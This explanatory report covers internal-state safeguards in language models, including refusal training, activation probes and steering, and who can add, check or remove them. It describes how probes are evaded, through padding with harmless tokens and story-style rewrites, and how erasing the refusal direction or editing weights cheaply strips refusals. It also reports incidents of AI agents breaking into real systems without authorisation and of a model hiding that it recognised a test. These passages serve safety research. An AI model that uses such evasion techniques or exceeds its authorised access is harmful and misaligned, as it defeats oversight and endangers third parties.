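# Who can add, check or remove internal-state safeguards in AI models: API providers, third-party hosts and open-weight users

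## What is an internal-state safeguard, and who handles a model before it reaches a user?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The companies that build these models add safety controls to stop them from helping with, say, a computer break-in or a biological weapon. An internal-state safeguard is a control that works on the numbers the model computes between input and output, while many other controls check only the input and output text. It can be a tendency to refuse that the developer trained into the model, a monitor that scores the internal numbers for signs of misuse, or an edit to those numbers while the model runs.

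Whether someone can add, check or remove such a safeguard depends mostly on whether they have the model file and operate the machines it runs on. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home does both, while someone using a chat app does neither. Cloud companies and hosting firms fall somewhere in between, and what they can do depends heavily on the details of the arrangement.

### One request, from text to answer

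In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the file takes up 60.8 GiB and holds 116.8 billion learned numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and every request.

Suppose a user asks how to reset a forgotten router password. Software around the model puts the question in a fixed chat format and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 201,088. The model turns each token into a list of 2,880 numbers and passes it through 36 layers. Each layer uses its own share of the model's weights to combine the list with information from earlier tokens, then adds the result to the list and passes it on. Engineers call this running list the residual stream. Activations are the numbers in the residual stream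 and the other temporary numbers that the layers compute. For a 100-token prompt, the residual stream alone contains about 10 million numbers across the 36 layers.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the layers again to get the next one. When the answer ends, the system can discard the activations, and the weights remain unchanged.

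A change to the weights affects every later request, while a change to the activations affects only the run in which it happens. People usually change weights on purpose by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. Developers fine-tune models before release, and anyone who has the weights file can do so afterwards.

Before anyone can use a model, its weights must be loaded into a serving stack, the software and hardware that run the model and carry requests and answers to and from it. At the centre of the stack there is usually an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which saves money by processing many users' requests at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a paper about a software library for reading activations in live services, describes how this makes activations harder to read. Each pass through the model's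 layers mixes long prompts and single new tokens from many users, and the mix changes at every step, so the library has to work out each time which row of numbers belongs to which request. The engines' ordinary extension points expose only the final token scores, not the activations before them. Reading activations therefore requires access to the engine's internals, and so the cooperation of whoever operates it.

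### Where each safeguard lives

A model's tendency to refuse requests is stored in its weights. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the gpt-oss training data, then taught the models to refuse a wide range of requests during the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This training set the weights so that a harmful prompt tends to produce activations that lead to a refusal (in many models, largely through a single "refusal direction" among the activations). The file contains no list of banned topics and no off switch. Because refusal depends on these activations, it counts as an internal-state safeguard, even though users see it only as text.

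Refusal is also a matter of degree. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the American company Reflection AI says that Beam, its 501-billion-weight model, refuses or redirects an average of 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with an average of 81.5% of harmless ones.

A probe is a separate and much smaller model attached to the serving stack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, start from the observation that training a model to reject harmful queries is not robust enough by itself, and so they add monitoring while the model is in use. The simplest probe is a weighted sum:

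score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is a list of activations from one layer, either for a single token or averaged over the prompt. The probe learns the numbers w and b, and the logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, engineers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels, without changing the model's weights. When the probe is in use, a score above a chosen threshold makes the system do something other than continue as normal.

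Real probes are a bit more elaborate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built at Reflection AI to detect people using Beam for hacking. It takes the 5,120 numbers per token that enter one layer about halfway through the model, condenses them to 64, and keeps a running memory of 128 numbers so that each score also reflects earlier parts of the conversation. The probe has 349,697 learned numbers, roughly one for every 1.4 million weights in Beam. The team set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that classified the same passages from their text.

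That gap does not prove that reading activations works better than reading text, because the probe was specialised for cyber misuse and trained on around a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 was given a written policy and one attempt per passage. On short, isolated requests, the text classifiers did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

A probe only produces a score, and other software has to act on it. In Khatri's library, the operator chooses whether generation stops or continues normally when a probe doesn't return a score in time. An operator can also have a probe log its scores without ever blocking anything.

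Steering changes activations while the model runs. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the basic form:

x ← x + αv

The operator adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the activations x at some layer, and α sets the strength of the addition. The list v represents a direction, which researchers commonly find by comparing average activations on two contrasting groups of examples. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how repeating the addition at successive tokens lets it influence a whole response. The weights don't change, so the model returns to its earlier behavior when the operator stops adding v.

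Steering could push a model toward a safe response when a probe raises an alert, and Alfano and colleagues intend theirs for this use. But steering is less mature than the other two. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) notes that research has focused mainly on constructing the directions and has left open how to judge whether steering is reliable under the constraints of a real service. The first version of Khatri's library can abort a request but cannot steer one.

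A text filter needs only text, so it works with any model, including one behind somebody else's API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model). OpenAI, for example, offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable pair of models that classify text according to a written policy the user supplies. A customer can put a filter like this in front of a rented model without asking anyone, which isn't possible with a probe. The probe for Beam works only on Beam because its inputs are the activations of one particular layer of that model.

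Because the text filter is independent of the model, it needs its own computation. Checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability can double the computation required, as Kramár and colleagues point out. A probe adds little because it reuses numbers the model has to compute anyway. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the same chips as Beam, with 64 people using the system at once, output fell by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own chip cut the loss to 0.6%.

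### Who handles the model

Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out a range of ways to release a model, rather than just "open" and "closed". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar range. At the most restricted level, users can reach the model only through a particular app. The next levels are an API, an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, and weights that anyone can download. Models with downloadable weights are called open-weight. Most of them are not open source in the full sense, because their developers withhold the training code and data.

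The ladder describes what a user can do, but for internal-state safeguards it is more useful to ask who has the weights and who runs the serving stack. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who runs the serving stack | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer | The text sent in, and sometimes fine-tuning examples |
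| Cloud company reselling a closed model | The developer and the cloud company | The cloud company, with the developer's software | Mostly the text sent in |
| Third-party host serving an open-weight model | Anyone who downloads them, including the host | The host | Mostly the text sent in |
| User running downloaded weights | The user | The user | Everything |

The simplest case is an API provider, a developer that keeps its weights private and sells access through its own service. One company trains the model to refuse certain requests, attaches the probes and sets the thresholds.

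When a cloud company resells a developer's model, the two companies split the work of handling it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* page describes a "deployment account" for each developer in each region, which the Bedrock team owns and operates. After the developer delivers its model, Amazon copies the developer's inference software into the account, and the developer has no access to the account, its logs, or customers' prompts and answers. A probe built into that software would presumably be copied too, but the developer could not log in to see whether it was firing. However, AWS's *Data retention* page lists a mode in which Amazon shares customers' data with the developer, and certain models require it.

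The developer of an open-weight model may have no part in serving it to users. A third-party host downloads the weights, loads them into its own stack and sells access, and it alone decides what else that stack includes. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that writes guidance for the industry, counts hosting services among the parties that discussions of open models often overlook, along with application developers and the "adapters" who modify models. Model repositories are a separate group that store files for download and may never run them.

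The last arrangement does not always need much equipment. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80 GB graphics chip, and the smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory, which some laptops have. But Alfano and colleagues used four data-centre chips to serve Beam.

The same model can reach people by several of these routes. Alibaba releases weights for its Qwen models and also sells access to Qwen through its own cloud, and IBM does much the same with its Granite models. A company that downloads the weights and runs them independently is not buying the developer's service (*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025), so it does not get any safeguards the developer built into that service. Whether Qwen has a probe therefore depends on who is running the copy.

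### Adding, checking and removing

Adding a safeguard means putting it in place by training refusal into the weights, attaching a probe, or switching on steering. Checking means confirming that the safeguard is present and working in the copy of the model that is answering. Removing means disabling a safeguard or weakening it until it no longer works. Raising a probe's threshold so high that it never fires counts as removal, even though the probe is still there.

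Adding or removing an internal-state safeguard generally requires control of the model's weights or serving stack. Refusal is encoded in the weights, and probes and steering run inside the stack. A customer who can only send and receive text controls neither, and so can't add or remove these safeguards.

Jailbreaks look like a counterexample. These are prompts worded so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse, and they need nothing but text. But a jailbreak gets around a refusal without removing it. The weights do not change, and the next person to ask plainly meets the same refusal as before. Safeguards elsewhere in the system keep working too. Gray Swan, a security testing company, attacked Beam with an automated adversary, and an estimated 8.27% of its attempts succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks with their probe attached, the share that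 both succeeded and escaped the probe was 0.56%. (The adversary had never faced the probe, so one that could practise against it might do better.)

Fine-tuning through an API is closer to a real exception, because the developer uses examples supplied by the customer to adjust the weights of a model for that customer. But the developer still has the weights file and runs the stack, and it can screen the examples or refuse the job.

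The rule applies less neatly to checking. A text-only customer can send test prompts and count the refusals, which gives some evidence. But a refusal might come from the weights, from a block that a probe triggered, or from an ordinary text filter, and the customer can't reliably tell which.

In 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a large model repository, investigated an intrusion into its own systems. Its security team gave the attack logs to leading models behind commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of malicious commands, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. The team had a legitimate purpose but could not turn the safeguards off, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

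When a developer releases a model's weights, the trained-in refusals are included, but probes and steering are not unless the developer publishes them separately and the new operator installs them. In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that companies using the models may need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. It also acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away, and that OpenAI could not then add new protections or revoke access.

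## What internal-state safeguards do API providers run, and who can switch them off?

An API provider controls both the weights and the serving stack, so it can add any internal-state safeguard and change it quickly. The large providers rely mainly on trained-in refusal and probes. By September 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had described probes built to run on their live traffic.

### How a linear probe reaches a decision

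Each token in a prompt has its own list of activations, so a probe has to get from many lists to a single decision. The simplest kind, a linear probe, does this by averaging. Kramár and colleagues use this version as a baseline for their Gemini probes:

score = σ( average over all tokens of (w · x) + b )

Here w, b and σ (the sigmoid) mean the same as before, and w · x is a weighted sum computed separately for each token.

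Suppose a model had only three activations per token, where a real one has thousands, and training had produced w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −2. A three-token prompt might give these sums:

| Token | Activations x | w · x |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 0) | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Second | (3, 0, 1) | 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 |
| Third | (2, 1, 1) | 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 |

The average is 4. Adding b gives 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the system flags the prompt. Nobody needs to know what the three activations mean, because w records a pattern from the training examples, in which harmful prompts tended to have high first and third activations and a low second one.

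The provider chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted to disrupt ordinary users very rarely.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with hacking among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard for any classifier to identify because attackers and defenders ask about the same things. For example, a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked counts as harmless in their data, although it shares most of its vocabulary with a request for help with a real attack.

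The averaging probe missed about 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones. The team made the long prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts of this type averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Suppose someone adds 97 harmless tokens, each with a weighted sum of 0, to the prompt in the three-number example. The total is still 12, but the average drops from 4 to 0.12 and the score from 0.88 to about 0.13. The model can still answer the harmful request, but the probe no longer flags it.

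The fix is to score a prompt by its worst stretch. The team's chosen probe slides a ten-token window along the text, computes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest. In the example, a three-token window would score 0.88 however much code came afterwards. On the real test set, the chosen probe missed 3% of the long attacks, though the team had trained it only on short prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

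Judging a long document by its highest-scoring stretch can cause false alarms, because it has many harmless passages that might score high. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

### Cascades

If every alarm means a refusal, a service with millions of users will refuse many harmless prompts even at a 1% false-alarm rate. A cascade deals with this by giving the probe two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if its score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Anything in between goes to a slower and more expensive classifier, usually a language model that reads the text.

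With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, the example prompt that scored 0.88 would get a second reading, but the padded version, which scored 0.13, would pass without one. A cascade can correct the probe's errors only on prompts that score between the thresholds. It can't catch an attack that scores below the lower one, which is why the failure on long inputs mattered so much.

Kramár and colleagues compared their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier. Flash was slightly more accurate, with a weighted error of 2.04% against 2.64% for the selected probe, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Combining the two in a cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Flash produced fewer errors than Flash alone, and the team found that a cascade could beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The share of requests sent to Flash differs from the share of the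 cost because prompts vary enormously in length. The error bars on accuracy overlap for most of these settings, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear.

The work informed probes that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", in which an attacker keeps changing the prompt until it gets past the defence. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as innocent-looking stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Each rewrite was a single attempt without feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker would presumably do better.

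### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The Gemini study covered only what users send in. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that also monitors the answer as the model writes it. The system is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's previous system had two text classifiers, one that checked the prompt and one that checked the answer without seeing the prompt. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, found two ways around it. They could scatter a request through a lot of harmless material, or get the model to answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. These disguises also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under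 another. The difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced accuracy even less.

Anthropic first developed an "exchange classifier", a language model that reads the question and the answer together. It was harder to fool than the old system but used 50% more compute. Adding a smaller language model as a first stage, along with other efficiency improvements, greatly reduced the compute needed. Replacing that smaller model with a probe reduced it further.

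Anthropic's probe takes activations from every layer of the model, while the Gemini probes use one layer near the middle. It produces a new score at each token, so the system can stop an answer halfway through. The score is smoothed over recent tokens so that one strange word can't trigger the probe. This takes little computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

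If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score still counts because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with the text classifier caught more attacks than using either alone.

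Cunningham and colleagues tested the system for a month from December 1, 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside the existing safeguards. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests. The table compares the four versions.

| System | Cost (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Red-team attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
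|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, two text classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The most impressive result is that the version with the probe uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. But they measured 0.073% for the old design themselves, so most of the improvement came before the probe. Both of the other new versions also refused slightly less traffic than the one with the probe.

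The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, which the team defines as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight. If the final system were exactly as weak as the exchange classifier, red-teamers would be expected to find about 1.75 serious weaknesses in that time, so finding only one doesn't show that the probe made the system stronger. It does suggest that Anthropic achieved the saving without an obvious loss of protection.

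Paid volunteers may also not be the strongest attackers. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal attacks on the two-stage version without a probe, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic has since automated more of this work. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. It compared the method with bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October.

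### What providers added later in 2026

OpenAI took a similar approach. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection against hacking: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that work while it runs, and later review of suspicious activity. With GPT-5.6, the company added "activation classifiers", another name for probes, to the second layer. For its next model, Astra, it put more work into the trained refusals. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain from training alone, but the other layers still have to deal with about one attempt in twelve.

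OpenAI also uses probes on its own staff's traffic, where it is more concerned about a model taking unauthorised actions than about malicious users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people. This cascade is longer than Anthropic's, but both start with the check that takes the least compute.

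In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost". It says the monitors check the model's reasoning and actions. They could do this from text alone, without reading activations, so it isn't clear that they count as internal-state safeguards.

When someone uses a model as an agent, a session might last hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a provider wants to interrupt only the harmful part. A single score for the whole conversation doesn't show where that part is, so in November 2026 Alfano and colleagues divided their training conversations into passages and labelled each one separately. In matched comparisons, probes trained this way were much better at locating the harm, while probes trained with one label per conversation were slightly better at telling whether a conversation contained any.

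In their detailed results, the probe raised its first alert before or during the first harmful passage in 1,865 of 2,828 harmful conversations, later in 795, and never in 168. A late alert can still end a session or lead to a ban, but by then the model may have given some of the help. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one successful attack to go unflagged. In the replayed attacks on Beam, that happened at least once for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks that Gray Swan's system tried.

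False alarms also vary a lot with the setting. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but 6.9% of the harmless conversations from actual deployments in the main test set.

Providers have another reason to want monitors of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's researchers expect problems to become harder to catch by reading what a model writes, because more of its reasoning now doesn't appear in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its working. If this trend continues, activations will hold evidence that is missing from the text.

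A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, so Anthropic is also working on tools that translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not written this in its output.

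That training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so an operator can't take them at face value. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such translation tools, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The linear probe in Anthropic's weapons classifier, by contrast, has a narrower job and has been tested much more.

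### The provider can switch them off

A provider can bypass or remove any of these safeguards. It can raise a probe's threshold, exempt an account, or start a copy of the model with no probe attached. Removing trained-in refusal takes more work because it is in the weights, but the provider can train another version. Google has done this with Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues thank the team behind the "helpful-only" variant. "Helpful-only" is the industry's term for a model trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals.

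Anthropic sells one model under two names with different protections, according to its June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 is for general use, and its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. The two products differ mostly in how Anthropic chooses to serve the model.

Providers also turn safeguards off for tests, because evaluators need to see the answers a safeguard would block to find out what a model could do if misused. The safety of the test then depends on its other precautions. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had intentionally left the models without cyber safeguards for evaluation, and a mistake in a third party's test environment had connected them to the internet.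 In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while running without cyber safeguards. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

During a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI tested its production safeguards retrospectively and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in, though this is its own judgement about a hypothetical. In a later simulation based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did so under the same conditions.

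When the blocking safeguards are off, other measures have to contain the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections for different stages. Researchers work with models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Once staff begin using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and it adds protections against misuse when customers get access. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

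### What a customer can do

Customers can't switch off the safeguards themselves, but they can ask the provider to. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Some of OpenAI's published capability results for Astra come from the Daybreak Blue configuration, and the company notes that the default service behaves differently. The model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and the monitoring of those accounts uses more context.

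Vetted access makes sense because a probe can only detect what is in the conversation. A security team studying a break-in and a criminal planning one can produce nearly identical activations. They differ in who they are, which a provider can ask about on an application form. But vetting takes time, and someone has to do it well. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, needed help during an emergency, so approval would have been useful only if they had obtained it beforehand. And a criminal who takes over a vetted account also gets its reduced safeguards.

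OpenAI lets ordinary users override one kind of interruption. If its monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For API customers, the task stops. OpenAI expects its safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at first, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

If the provider offers it, a customer can also fine-tune the model, which can weaken its refusals. The provider still runs the fine-tuned model, so it can test the model before serving it and keep its probes attached. The probes may need adjusting, because changing the weights changes the activations. A threshold that once produced one false alarm in 2,000 could produce more, or miss more attacks. The provider would have to measure the probe again on the fine-tuned model to know.

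### Why the weights have to stay secret

The provider has control only because nobody else can run the model without its permission. Its staff can ban an account, and they can tighten a threshold after a new jailbreak appears or withdraw a model for every customer at once. If someone steals the weights, the provider loses these powers over the stolen copy. The thief can try to remove the trained-in refusals, and would have no reason to run the probes even after stealing those too.

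A set of weights is also an ordinary file that someone can copy. The weights for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI gives away, would fit on a cheap USB stick. The leading closed models are probably much larger, but their owners have to keep copies on many machines to serve customers, and selling through a cloud company puts copies on that company's machines too. Each copy needs protection from outsiders and employees.

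Tests of probes and classifiers don't measure any of this. In 1,736 hours of red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues tested what people could get out of Claude by prompting it. Somebody with a stolen copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could run it without the safeguards they tested.

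## What is the evidence that one internal direction controls refusal?

The refusal behavior a model learns in training comes with its weights file. In many open-weight models, this behavior is easy to switch off because it depends heavily on one pattern in the activations. Researchers call this pattern the refusal direction.

A direction is a fixed pattern across the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. It can combine many of those numbers, just as north-east combines north and east on a map. Researchers can measure how strongly a pattern is present while a model reads a prompt. But a pattern that is strong for harmful requests and weak for harmless ones might accompany refusals without causing them. To test whether it causes them, researchers need to change the activations and see what the model does.

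### Two tests of cause

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment on 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Some developers had taught refusal with example answers and others with people's preferences between answers, so a result common to all 13 was unlikely to be due to one company's training.

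In the first test, the team erased the refusal direction while each model processed 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the requests. With the direction erased, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. For example, Llama-3 8B normally refused to write an article falsely claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, but it wrote the article when the direction was erased.

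The team scored the answers in two ways, because a model can omit its usual apology and still give no harmful help. It checked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and used a separate model to classify whether each answer was unsafe.

In the second test, the team added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

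The first test suggests that the direction is necessary for refusal, since the models largely stop refusing without it. The second suggests that it is sufficient, since adding it makes them refuse harmless requests. The two results are stronger together because erasing the direction might stop refusals only by damaging the model, but that wouldn't explain why adding the same direction makes the model refuse a question about yoga.

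Some evidence also suggests that jailbreaks work by suppressing this direction. Arditi and colleagues tested a nonsense string that makes Qwen 1.8B comply with a harmful request when a user adds it to the prompt. The string reduced the model's activation along the refusal direction to about the level found with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. They tested only one string on one model, so the result doesn't show how jailbreaks work in general.

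### How often the edited models complied

Arditi and colleagues tested six models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, before and after removing the refusal direction. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with, according to the benchmark's own classifier. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text.

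| Model | Before removal, default system prompt | After removal, default system prompt | After removal, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The Qwen models complied with most requests with or without a system prompt. The Llama-2 models kept refusing most requests when the default system prompt was included. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording doesn't fully explain the gap. The two families may respond differently to system prompts.

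The relevant column depends on who runs the model. Someone running Llama-2 7B on their own computer can delete the system prompt, so the 79.9% figure applies. If a company serves an edited copy behind its own system prompt, the model might keep some protection, as with Llama-2, or hardly any, as with Qwen.

The 0.0% for Llama-2 7B was measured with the system prompt and the 79.9% without it, so the difference reflects both the edit and the removal of the prompt. The classifier judged whether a model complied, not whether its answer was accurate enough to help anyone do harm. Both model families date from 2023, so the results may not hold for newer models.

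A jailbreak that computes a separate string of text for each request succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen 7B and 34.5% on Llama-2 7B. Removing the refusal direction succeeded about as often on Qwen 7B and less often on Llama-2 7B with its default prompt, but it only has to be done once, and users can then ask in plain words.

### From a temporary change to a permanent one

Erasing a direction while a model runs is a form of steering, so it is temporary. But Arditi and colleagues showed mathematically that a one-time edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. The edit requires no retraining, and they estimated that the computing would cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

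This matters for governance because the two kinds of change leave different people in control. Steering lasts only while a serving stack applies it, so whoever runs the stack can be held to account for it. An edited weights file works in an ordinary stack, so one person can edit it and others can store it, serve it and type in the questions. Only the editor needs to know anything about activations. A rule about how operators run their models would cover steering but could miss an edit that someone else made months earlier.

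People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning before 2024, so Arditi and colleagues judged that their method lowered the barrier only slightly and did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. That seems right for the models they studied. Their work added an explanation of why refusals are so fragile and a cheaper way to remove them.

### Does a model have only one refusal direction?

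The two tests support the claim that one direction is enough to control refusal, but they can't show that it is the only direction that can. The word "single" in the paper's title could mean either.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found other directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Some of these directions form what the team calls a cone, in which every mixture of the directions also controls refusal. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, although the weakest directions worked less well as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

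A cone contains infinitely many directions, but they could all reflect one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for independent directions, meaning that erasing one doesn't change the strength of the other at any layer. This is stricter than requiring the directions to be at right angles, because erasing one direction often weakened another at right angles to it in later layers.

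Several directions passed the stricter test, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together reduced refusal further, which suggests that they affect refusal in partly different ways. The team used the same target answers in every search, so it may have missed mechanisms that are more distinct.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues measured how many directions are needed to control refusal. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction gave nearly all the control available in both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and using up to five added little. Different directions also worked about equally well.

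These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A model has several directions that control safety refusals, and one of them is usually enough on its own. Evidence that one is enough is still limited outside the original 13 models, since Wang and colleagues tested two small models on 50 requests per setting.

### Do all refusals depend on it?

Models may decline a request because it is dangerous, because the user forgot to attach a document, or because it asks about the model's childhood, among other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 types of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They measured how alike the directions for these types were with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

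In Gemma 2 9B, different types of refusal don't share one identical direction. The typical similarity between two types was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. Refusals based on safety or content policy resembled each other more than they resembled refusals over missing information or abilities.

But adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the team increased the strength, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until in most cases they refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. One direction produced replies about the model not being human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

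The likely reason is that the directions share most of their features. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features. At each of three layers in Gemma 2 9B, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with each of 11 types of refusal. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists.

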